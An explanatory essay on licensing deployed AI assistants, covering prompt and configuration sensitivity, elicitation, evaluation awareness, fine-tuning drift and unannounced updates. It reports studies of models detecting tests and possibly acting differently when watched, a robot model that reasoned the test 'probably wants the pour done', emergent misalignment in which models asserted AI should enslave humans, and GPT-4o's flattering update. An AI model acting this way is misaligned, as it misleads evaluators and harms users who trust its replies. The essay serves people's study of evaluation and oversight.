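Where the average does vary, an authority can estimate how many prompts would fall below its pass mark. Suppose that the refill assistant averages 75 across all the prompts that pharmacies might reasonably write, and that the pass mark is 60. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the share of prompts below the mark is

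share below = Φ((60 − 75) / s)

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the mark is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, and about 0.6% of prompts fail. With a standard deviation of 10, it is only 1.5 below, and about 7% fail. If 10,000 pharmacies each wrote their own prompt, about 60 would be running a failing assistant in the first case and nearly 670 in the second. The mean is 75 in both, so an authority that published only the average couldn't tell them apart.

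The bell curve is an assumption. A few layouts in the older experiments performed very badly, and if real prompts include a similar group, more prompts will fail than the formula predicts.

### What the prompt tells the model to do

Adding or removing an instruction can change a model's behavior much more than rewording it. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models clinical questions with an added instruction about whether the evidence was sufficient. On a set of 80 cases, the instruction cut the rate of unsafe overconfidence in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by 29 percentage points. Two reworded versions cut it by 29 and 28 points, so the exact wording made almost no difference.

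*RAG-Stress* (2026) found the same pattern in models that answer from supplied documents. Replacing a loose instruction about using the documents with a strict one shifted the results by about 8 to 12 points, and paraphrasing both instructions changed that gap by less than two points.

A licence could therefore let a pharmacy tidy up its system prompt but require approval before it adds or removes an instruction. The distinction would sometimes be unclear, because an instruction such as "Keep replies short" looks like a matter of style but could lead the assistant to leave out a warning. Changes other than prompt edits can matter too. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5 (2026)*, a survey of OpenAI's models, concludes that later models depend less on carefully chosen examples but can still be sensitive to the requested output format, the order of turns in a conversation and the available tools.

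### Tools and computing effort

Customers can often choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers. More reasoning takes longer and costs more. *PointerBench* (2026) measured the effect of reasoning on 1,500 tasks that required a model to point to the right place on a computer screen. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) measured its effect on checking legal citations, and Ku switched reasoning off in two of the models that took the law school test. Access to tools can also vary. A page on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, gives Claude Mythos Preview's scores with and without web search and code execution.

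| Model | Task | Change in configuration | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Pointing at a screen | Reasoning off → low | 67.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Pointing at a screen | Reasoning low → medium | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Pointing at a screen | Reasoning off → low | 51.6% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Pointing at a screen | Reasoning off → low | 68.7% | 66.9% |
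| GPT-5.4 | Hard citation cases, share correctly flagged | Reasoning off → high | 64% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | Law school admission test | Reasoning off → on | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Humanity's Last Exam | No tools → tools | 56.8% | 64.7% |

Several of these differences are large enough to decide whether a system passes. If the pass mark for hard citation cases were 75%, GPT-5.4 would pass with reasoning at high effort and fail with it switched off. The false alarm rate was about 14% in both settings, so the higher score with reasoning didn't come just from flagging more of everything. Switching reasoning off nearly quadrupled GPT-5's error rate on the law school test, from 1.2% to 4.5%.

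Companies would have an incentive to take the exam with the model set to high effort, then lower the setting to save money on each request. The licence would have to state the effort level, and the authority would need usage records to check it.

Setting a minimum effort level might not be enough either, because a system that passes at one level may fail at a higher one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with a little reasoning than with none, although it improved to 72.2% at medium effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally stated that the model did best at maximum effort on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. Two days later, the company corrected this to "high effort".

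Tools raise a further difficulty because their contents can change even if the licence names them. The web search that helped Mythos Preview returns different pages from one month to the next, and a pharmacy's drug database also changes. Testing on Humanity's Last Exam had a related problem. Some web pages discuss its questions, so the testers had to block known sources and mark answers wrong if the model had looked them up.

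### Reliable minimum and best performance

An authority that licenses the refill assistant wants to know how well it will reliably perform in ordinary use. When governments and developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, they want to know how much a model could do at its best. Trying to bring out that best performance through prompts, tools or further training is called elicitation.

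OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards that customers get, to measure the full extent of its ability to attack software. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. With the safeguards on, Astra might have scored low and seemed safer than it is, since someone might get around them. But a security firm that wanted to license Astra to check its own software would learn little from the 100% score, because its staff would be using the version with safeguards.

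Mistakes in elicitation affect competence exams and danger tests in opposite ways. If testers elicit too little of a system's ability, a competence exam may fail a good system, which is a waste, and a danger test may clear a dangerous one. If they elicit more than customers will, the competence exam overstates the performance customers will get.

The two tests also treat repeated attempts differently. If a system succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then over k attempts

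probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

probability of success every time = p^k

With five attempts, the two diverge quickly:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so even the bottom row matters in a danger test. A patient usually makes a request once and acts on the reply, and a pharmacy handles thousands of such requests, so a competence exam has to be based on the last column. Even the system in the top row would succeed on all five attempts only 59% of the time.

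The independence assumption matters because a system that always succeeds at the same 90% of tasks also has a 90% success rate, but it completes those tasks five times out of five. Such a system is easier to license, because an authority can find the other 10% and exclude them from the system's scope of practice. On the law school test, Ku found that GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 93% of questions, and that the best models usually repeated their mistakes too. Rabanser and colleagues found agents less predictable. Agents that could do a task often did not succeed on every attempt, even though the team had set the models' randomness to zero wherever that setting existed. They suggest that the cause may be small differences in how busy servers carry out the arithmetic.

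Running one set of tasks once, in one configuration, doesn't show how often the system would repeat a success or what a determined tester could get it to do. A competence exam and a danger test can share questions, but the exam needs many runs in the configuration customers will use, while the danger test needs a search for the configuration in which the system is most capable.

Rabanser and colleagues add that the reliability a system needs depends on how independently it works. A system that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but is unacceptable when it works on its own.

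### Choosing among 1,200 configurations

Suppose that pharmacies use 20 different system prompts, 5 sets of tools, 4 effort levels and 3 languages. That makes

20 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 1,200 configurations

Testing 1,200 configurations on 1,000 refill requests each would produce 1.2 million answers. If a pharmacist took two minutes to grade each answer, the grading would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. Software can grade far faster, but the choice of grader can change the result. In one part of the clinical experiment on evidence-sufficiency instructions, the measured benefit fell from 19 points to under 6 when a different model graded the answers.

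The authority could test a random sample instead. If it tested 60 of the 1,200 configurations and all passed, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 60 of the 1,200 would fail. It would have to test 300, again with no failures, to lower that number to about 10. Random sampling also wouldn't show which of the untested configurations would fail.

A planned sample does better if the authority has some idea of how the parts interact. The authority could start from one standard configuration and change one part at a time, which takes 1 + 19 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 29 tests. This would reveal a bad prompt or a bad tool set, but not a prompt that fails only with a particular tool set. A set of 100 configurations can include every possible pair of options. Testing it would catch many of these combined faults, but could miss those that appear only when three particular options are used together.

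A lower score in one language may not mean that the model knows less in that language. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing? (2026)* found that gaps between English and Spanish scores narrowed when the scoring allowed for paraphrases of the answer options. An authority that translated its English exam literally might restrict the assistant's use in Spanish because of a badly phrased question.

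Searching for the worst plausible configuration is more cautious. Sclar and colleagues developed a program that does this efficiently for prompt layouts. It tests each layout on a few questions, then runs more tests on those that seem likely to be the best or worst. On a task with 320 layouts and 2,500 questions, it could estimate the gap between best and worst to within two points using 5% of the possible tests. For GPT-3.5, a search cost less than $10 per task on average.

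Such a search has limits. Sclar and colleagues found that the effect of one small change to a layout didn't predict the effect of the next, so a tester can't find the worst layout by making a prompt gradually worse. Layouts that were bad for one model weren't reliably bad for another, so every model would need its own search. The lowest of 320 noisy scores will usually be partly due to bad luck, so the authority should retest that configuration on fresh questions before failing it. Someone also has to decide which prompts are plausible. If the authority accepts too wide a range, it will refuse good systems because of prompts that no pharmacy would write.

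The third option is to license one locked configuration, much as a reactor operator's licence covers one plant and only the listed controls. This needs the fewest tests and gives the clearest result, provided the developer also keeps the parameters fixed. However, a pharmacy that finds a missing instruction in its prompt can't add it until the authority has tested the new version, so a known fault could stay in use. Small pharmacies might all have to adopt a standard configuration because they couldn't afford an exam for their own, and they would then share its weaknesses.

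A pharmacy also can't lock everything, because patients choose their own words and some will write in Spanish. The sensible compromise is to lock the settings the company controls and sample the rest. Fixing the prompt, tools and effort level reduces the 1,200 configurations to three, one for each language. The authority could then spend its budget on asking the same questions in the words of many different patients, which is where instability in individual answers is most likely to do harm.

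### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

A model may behave differently in an exam than in real use if the examiners' requests look different from real ones. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 records of models at work in both settings and asked nine leading models which setting each record came from. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work (guessing scores 0.5). *Xeno-Interpretability (2026)* notes that even the best of these models fell short of a simple human baseline.

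*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, tested 12 models on a new collection of 746 records. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Needham and colleagues because the records and questions differ.

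The measurement also depends on the prompt. For some tests of coding and office work, GPT-5.4 almost never identified the record as a test when Li and colleagues asked about the motivation behind it, but usually did when they asked about its origin. They wanted to know the most that a model could detect, so they chose the most revealing questions for each model separately, which is another example of elicitation.

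These scores show that models can often recognise a test when asked to. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on how often a model would recognise a test unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified. The scores don't show that a model considers whether it is being tested during an exam, or that it behaves differently if it does.

*SayDo (2026)* tested models that control robots and examined their written reasoning where it was available. In hazardous tasks, the reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of cases where it responded once and 6% of cases where it controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the cases where a model seemed to suspect a test. It acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the cases where it didn't.

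That comparison doesn't prove that suspicion made the model more careful, because some tasks may be both more obviously artificial and easier to handle safely. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that the task was a simulated test in which the right response might be to refuse. It then wrote that the test "probably wants the pour done", and the robot poured. The researchers found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes.

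Experiments that change a model's internals are stronger evidence of cause and effect. Li and colleagues cite several in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's internal signs of recognising a test, and its behaviour on safety tests shifted. *The Evaluation Differential (2026)* describes a related problem at OpenAI. Training meant to stop models acting covertly reduced such behaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may reflect better recognition of tests.

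How much this distorts an exam depends on two differences. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a fraction a of exam cases and a fraction b of real ones, and that its rate of unsafe behaviour is u₁ when it suspects a test and u₀ when it doesn't. If suspicion is the only thing that differs between the exam and real use, the exam understates the real rate by

(a − b) × (u₀ − u₁)

Suppose a model behaves unsafely in 39% of cases when it does not suspect a test and in 24% when it does. If it suspected a test in half the exam cases and never in real use, the exam would understate the real rate by 7.5 points. The error would disappear if the model suspected a test equally often in the exam and in real use.

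*Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* compares safety tests with real traffic by counting how often the model stated that it was being tested. The rates were similar, except in one set of tests designed to trick the model into breaking its rules. This is a useful check on whether an exam looks realistic, but it counts only explicit statements, and the report warns that a model's failure to mention a test doesn't show that it is unaware of one.

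For a competence licence, the effect should also depend on what the exam measures. A model can't recall a drug interaction it never learned, even if it detects that it is being tested, so a right answer is good evidence of knowledge either way. But conduct, such as checking the patient's record every time or admitting uncertainty, may depend on whether the model treats the request as a test. Human candidates also behave better in front of an examiner, but the fear of losing their licence gives them a reason to stay careful afterwards.

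Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution. It said that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

Some exams are easier to disguise as real use than others. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study (2026)*, from the UK AI Security Institute, separates clues that a model is being tested into those in the task and those in the test environment. Tests of extreme situations may always look suspicious, because models are seldom used in them. A refill exam would be easier to disguise because its tasks are routine. An authority could take real requests, remove the patients' identities and run them through the pharmacy's own software, which would leave few clues of either kind. Rare emergencies would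 be harder to disguise, because examiners would have to write most of those cases themselves. A careless reply could also do the most harm in these cases.

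## Fine-tuning and unannounced updates: whether the licensed system is still the one tested

Locking the prompt, tools and effort level fixes a configuration only if nobody changes the model or the software that runs it. Suppose an authority licenses a clinical assistant after a thorough exam. A hospital then fine-tunes the model on its own discharge notes. A few months later, the company that hosts the model compresses it to run on cheaper hardware. The following year, the developer replaces it with a new model under the same product name. The hospital's staff see the same screen throughout, and it is unclear which of these changes caused the licence to lapse.

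A licence that covers one exact set of parameters would have lapsed on the day of the fine-tuning, while one that covers whatever the developer sells under that name would still be in force, even though the version the authority tested is no longer in use. A more practical rule would end the licence when the system's behaviour changes enough to matter, but someone would have to notice and measure the change.

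Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things the new training never touched, and nobody can find out by asking the model. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the same altered parameters produce the model's description of itself. Pilot licensing rarely faces this problem. Training for a new type rating doesn't normally make pilots careless about fuel or rude to controllers, and a pilot who falls ill usually knows it and can stay on the ground. An airline also can't put a different person in the cockpit under the same name, as a developer can with a model.

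Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe the problem more exactly. A certificate makes two claims: that some configuration passed, and that people who use the product today reach that configuration. Let r(i, c) be the configuration that someone reaches by using the name i on occasion c. The name is stable over a set of occasions C if

r(i, c) = s for every c in C

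where s is a single configuration. The occasions can differ by date, region or customer. If the name isn't stable over the period and places that a certificate covers, the exam result may still be true of some system, but nobody can tell which one.

Uncertainty about which version of a model is in use has already hampered regulators. In December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States took action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

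### Why narrow training can have wide effects

A language model has no separate compartment for discharge notes. The same parameters produce all its answers, and fine-tuning moves them in whatever direction reduces the error on the new examples. Let L_notes be the error on discharge notes and L_other the error on some other task, such as advising a patient who has taken too many tablets. After one small training step of size η, the error on the other task changes by roughly

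change in L_other ≈ −η × (∇L_notes · ∇L_other)

Each ∇ is a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases that error fastest. Training on notes also improves the advice if the two gradients point the same way, and makes it worse if they point in opposite directions. The hospital's training measures only L_notes, so the hospital won't know which has happened unless it tests the advice too.

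Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a striking side effect of fine-tuning, which they call emergent misalignment, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. Some replies asserted that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice.

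To measure this, the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the replies for harm. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0% of the time before the fine-tuning and 20% afterwards. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. A test of coding skill would not have revealed this misalignment. The researchers selected the questions themselves, and they caution that the results may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

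Training on secure code did not have the same effect. Betley's *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) first reported that training on the insecure code also lacked this effect when the user had explicitly asked for flaws, for example to teach a security class. The code was equally bad whether or not the user had asked for flaws, so the content of the examples can't be the whole cause. The team hypothesizes that the intent the examples imply also matters. In work that Betley and colleagues review, researchers found that training on insecure code strengthens certain patterns of internal activity, including one they named a "toxic persona", and that these patterns then influence replies on unrelated subjects.

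Some remedies partly work. Suppressing the relevant activity during training can greatly reduce the effect, as can brief further training on harmless examples, even ones from a different field. Mixing good examples with bad ones also helps, and in one study the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. Stopping the training early is less promising, because the model's coding and its wider behaviour don't change together.

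The effect also varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. If this holds up, an authority could focus a re-test on the questions the model is most likely to answer badly.

### What a hospital should expect

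A hospital's notes aren't written to do harm, so fine-tuning on them should have a much smaller effect. Kaplan fine-tuned several versions of two small open models on correct medical advice, advice with subtle, harmful errors, or mixtures of the two. Harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more likely to comply with harmful requests. Correct advice had far less effect. Effects also vary between models. In another study that Kaplan cites, training nine open models on insecure code raised their rate of misaligned answers only from 0.07% to 0.68%.

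A model fine-tuned on good data still needs to be re-tested. Kaplan cites Qi and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can weaken the safeguards a developer has trained into a model. A hospital could therefore end up with a model that writes better notes but is less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

The re-test also has to account for whether the model reasons before it answers, which is optional in one of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B. With reasoning on, a version trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful was indistinguishable from one trained only on correct advice. The effect appeared in its answers only when 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. If a hospital's system passed the re-test with reasoning on, and the hospital then turned reasoning off to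 save money, the system could show a fault the examiners had never seen.

In an early trial of Kaplan's questions, an average over seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same because the changes were concentrated in two of them. An authority should therefore set a separate pass mark for each kind of behaviour it cares about. Kaplan's experiments used small models and deliberately bad data, so they don't show how often a hospital would run into this problem.

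### Compression

Hosts often compress a model by storing each parameter less precisely, which is called quantization. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 50 gigabytes at four. A four-bit number has only 16 possible values, so compression changes nearly every parameter slightly. Compression is meant to leave behaviour almost unchanged, and an authority could check this with a much shorter test than a new model would need.

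The authority first has to know about the compression. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined seven companies that host other developers' models. Only Together AI disclosed how precisely it stored each model's parameters. Together AI served OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq offered the same model without disclosing the precision.

### Did GPT-4 get worse?

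*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of a model changing while keeping the same name. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the result that drew the most attention, GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the model's behaviour had changed but its capability had not. The first version of the study had used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. They tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that neither version could do the task, because the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The March version listed the divisors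 it needed to check but didn't check them.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the 84.0% and 51.1% come from that revised test. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, but Chen and colleagues drew at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those end in 5 or an even digit. A system that answered "composite" for those and "prime" for everything else would score about 84%, the same as the March GPT-4. The score is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 could do more than check last digits, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 relied on them.

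GPT-4 also remained capable in the coding test. The share of its programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in extra formatting marks, which broke customers' software. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs worked, more than in March.

An authority needs to know both what a system does and what it could do. A patient is affected only by what the assistant does, so a change in its behaviour is enough to justify suspending it. The remedy depends on whether the assistant still has the capability. A doctor who has stopped washing their hands needs discipline, while one who has forgotten how to read an X-ray needs retraining. Similarly, a new line in the prompt might restore a behaviour, but not knowledge the model has lost.

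The study's medical results are closer to a licensing exam. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score slipped from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If a is the share of questions that went from right to wrong and b is the share that went from wrong to right, then

a − b = 4.2% and a + b ≤ 12.2%

so a is between 4.2% and 8.2%. Up to one question in twelve may have become a new error. Both versions scored well above 60%, the approximate pass mark for human candidates, so an authority that looked only at the pass mark would not have noticed.

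### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes seem to have weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

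The GPT‑4o update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company had not proactively announced the update to them.

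A fixed test battery of medical questions would probably have missed this fault too, because a model can flatter people and still name the right drug. It would have caught the fault only if it included users who wanted agreement. In the pharmacy, one such case might be a patient who has stopped taking blood pressure tablets because they feel well and asks the assistant to confirm that this is sensible. Such cases are easy to write, and OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but it had no test for it that could block a release. It has since said it will add one.

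The episode also shows the value of human examiners. The testers' unease was better evidence than the scores, and OpenAI says it should have paid closer attention to that unease. An authority that relied only on automated re-testing would get no such warning.

### Faults in the serving software

A system can also get worse when nobody has retrained the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. In the third, a change to the company's code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions, which sometimes made the system ignore the most likely next word.

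The misrouting began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Anthropic's tests did not pick up the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company fixed the faults over the first half of September and said it would start running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

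A licensing authority's test battery might not have done better. Suppose it had 1,000 questions, Claude normally got 90% right, and misrouting made an answer 20 percentage points more likely to be wrong (an invented figure). If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the average score would fall by 0.16 points, far less than the chance variation of up to about one point. If 16% were misrouted, it would fall by 3.2 points, which the authority could probably detect, but only if it ran the battery through the live service during the hour when misrouting was that common. If it tested a separate copy of the model, it would find nothing wrong at any time.

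The stray characters would have been easier to catch, because software can check every English reply for Thai script without knowing the right answer. Anthropic has added such a check.

Similar problems appeared in 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes. The company lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March, introduced a bug on 26 March that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added a prompt instruction on 16 April that limited the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression from the instruction. Broader testing later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after its release. The models sold directly to developers were unaffected, so an authority that tested only those would have missed all three problems.

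Kirgis and colleagues (2026), whose work Kaplan cites, tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The change is unexplained, but OpenAI could update the model behind that name without changing the name.

### Pinned versions and hashes

Customers can guard against unannounced updates by pinning the version, so that their requests always go to one dated release. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied offer versioned names, but only five document a name that customers can pin. Many customers instead use an alias, a general name that the developer redirects to different releases over time. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases in 19 months.

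A pinned model name doesn't guarantee an unchanged system. Ristea and Mavroudis sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names over two months and recorded the code OpenAI returned with each response to identify the configuration that produced it. Across 69,600 observations, every name returned more than one code. A pinned version of GPT-4o from May 2024 returned the fewest, with 37. This is good evidence that the serving software kept changing, but not that the answers got worse, because a new code could reflect a harmless change such as different hardware. OpenAI doesn't publish the codes' precise meaning, so an outside examiner can't tell from them whether a change was harmless.

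A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, would give firmer proof, because changing even one parameter almost certainly produces a different string. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents, so an examiner can record the hash at the exam and ask for the same version later. None of the nine developers gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one in its published safety tests. Anthropic comes closest, by naming the fixed version it tested.

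Even with a hash, outsiders must trust the host to serve the file it identifies. In a stronger scheme, secure hardware would sign each answer together with a record of the model and software that produced it. The developer would have to cooperate, and Ristea and Mavroudis say the infrastructure to do this at commercial scale doesn't yet exist. Outsiders could instead compare a model's answers with earlier ones, but a developer that knew the questions could tune a new version to pass.

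Pinning the model and hashing its parameters would have helped with some of the faults above but not others:

| Change | Would pinning the model prevent it? | Would a hash of the parameters reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's flattering update | Yes, where customers can pin | Yes |
| Anthropic's compiler fault | No | No |
| Claude Code's limit on reply length | No | No |
| Undisclosed compression by a host | Not reliably | Yes |

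The hash would reveal changes to the prompt and serving software only if it covered them too. It would then change with every routine repair, so the authority would have to decide which changes mattered.

Pinning a model to one version blocks repairs as well as faults. A pharmacy pinned to the version before OpenAI's April update would have avoided the flattery, but one pinned to the update itself would have kept it after everyone else had returned to the earlier version. A licence should therefore let a company return to an earlier tested version at once, without a new exam, and allow urgent repairs subject to a quick re-test. Pinning is also temporary, because developers retire old models, and a licence for a pinned model in effect expires when the last host switches it off. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, and Amazon listed it for another 143 days.

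### Change logs and gates

If the model has to change, the authority needs to know when and how. Eight of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study publish release notes, but these cover launches and prices more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models. Only two developers flag changes that affect safety. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring a logged notice for a new prompt, filter or tool, updated documentation for a measurable drift in behaviour, and a full re-evaluation for a large shift in capability or refusals. They do not specify the thresholds, and they acknowledge that developers might tune their systems to the tests that trigger these duties.

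Companies that use a model can do some of the checking themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update until someone has reviewed any failure on safety or performance tests. The pharmacy could use such a gate before a new version reached its patients, if the developer kept the old version running in the meantime.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language-model systems, offers a simple measure for such a gate. If g_t(x) is what version t does with request x, such as answering it or passing it to a person, then the drift between two versions is

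D = P(g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x))

Suppose the pharmacy runs 1,000 old refill requests through both versions. The new version refers 30 requests that the old one approved and approves 10 that the old one referred, so D is 4%. A pharmacist should review the 10 new approvals first, because they are more likely to cause harm. D doesn't count a wrong dose in the reply to a request that both versions approved, so the pharmacy must also check what the replies say.

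### Duties on whoever changes the model

A hospital that fine-tunes a licensed model should have to apply for a licence for its own version, because the developer can't answer for training it didn't do. The developer's exam results could still count as evidence, but the hospital would have to repeat the conduct tests and show that the model's notes had improved. A host that compresses the model should declare the change and show that the compressed version behaves like the original. A new model released under the old name needs a full exam.

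Exempting small amounts of fine-tuning would be risky because the content of the training data matters at least as much as the amount of computing. The European Commission's guidelines include an indicative threshold based on computing power, but Betley's team changed GPT-4o's behaviour across unrelated subjects by fine-tuning it on only 6,000 examples.

Models with published parameters are harder to control because anyone can download, alter and share them, often under much the same name. A licence for such a model in general would give little assurance about any particular copy. But a licence for one pharmacy's copy could give more assurance than a licence for a hosted model, because the pharmacy can keep the file on its own computers, where the developer can't replace it, and the authority can keep an identical copy to test at any time. The pharmacy would then have to find out about newly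 discovered faults and install the repairs itself.

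## Re-testing: when it is due and what it can detect

A hospital that fine-tunes a licensed model knows it has changed the system and can apply for a new exam. Premise 4, that re-testing catches any change in time, must also hold for changes that nobody declares. An authority can require a re-test on a fixed date, after a specified event such as a change of model, or when a measurement from daily use moves outside its normal range. The re-test then needs enough good questions to detect the change.

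### Renewal by calendar

Human licences mostly come up for renewal on set dates, and the EU's AI Act also sets time limits. Under the Act's *Article 44*, a certificate from an outside assessor lasts up to five years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and up to four years for other high-risk uses. Extending it requires a re-assessment. But for most of the other uses, including hiring, providers assess their own systems, so they have no certificate to renew.

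Four years is a long time in AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon": the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year, that gives

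2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

or roughly a tenfold increase. METR's earlier estimate was a doubling every seven months, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, which works out at about 3.3-fold a year. An authority that had chosen its renewal interval to suit the earlier pace would already need to shorten it.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would put the yearly increase between about eightfold and thirteenfold. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

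These figures compare successive models and don't measure drift in a fixed one. If a pharmacy pinned its model in January, it would have the same model a year later, barring serving faults, and an annual exam would mostly confirm the old result. A pharmacy that always moved to the newest model might change models several times between exams. Each new model would probably be more capable overall, but it could be worse at something the pharmacy relies on, and an annual exam might not reveal this for months.

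Fixed re-testing dates are still useful for changes outside the system. New drugs appear and prescribing guidelines change, so an unchanged model's answers can become wrong. An expiry date also covers systems that nobody maintains. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tried to certify a program for recognising facial emotions that no longer had a development team. Nobody would have reported a change in such a system or responded to a warning about it, but a licence with an end date would have lapsed anyway.

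### Substantial modification in EU law

Event-based rules must define which events count. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Its *Article 43* adds that if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented aren't substantial modifications.

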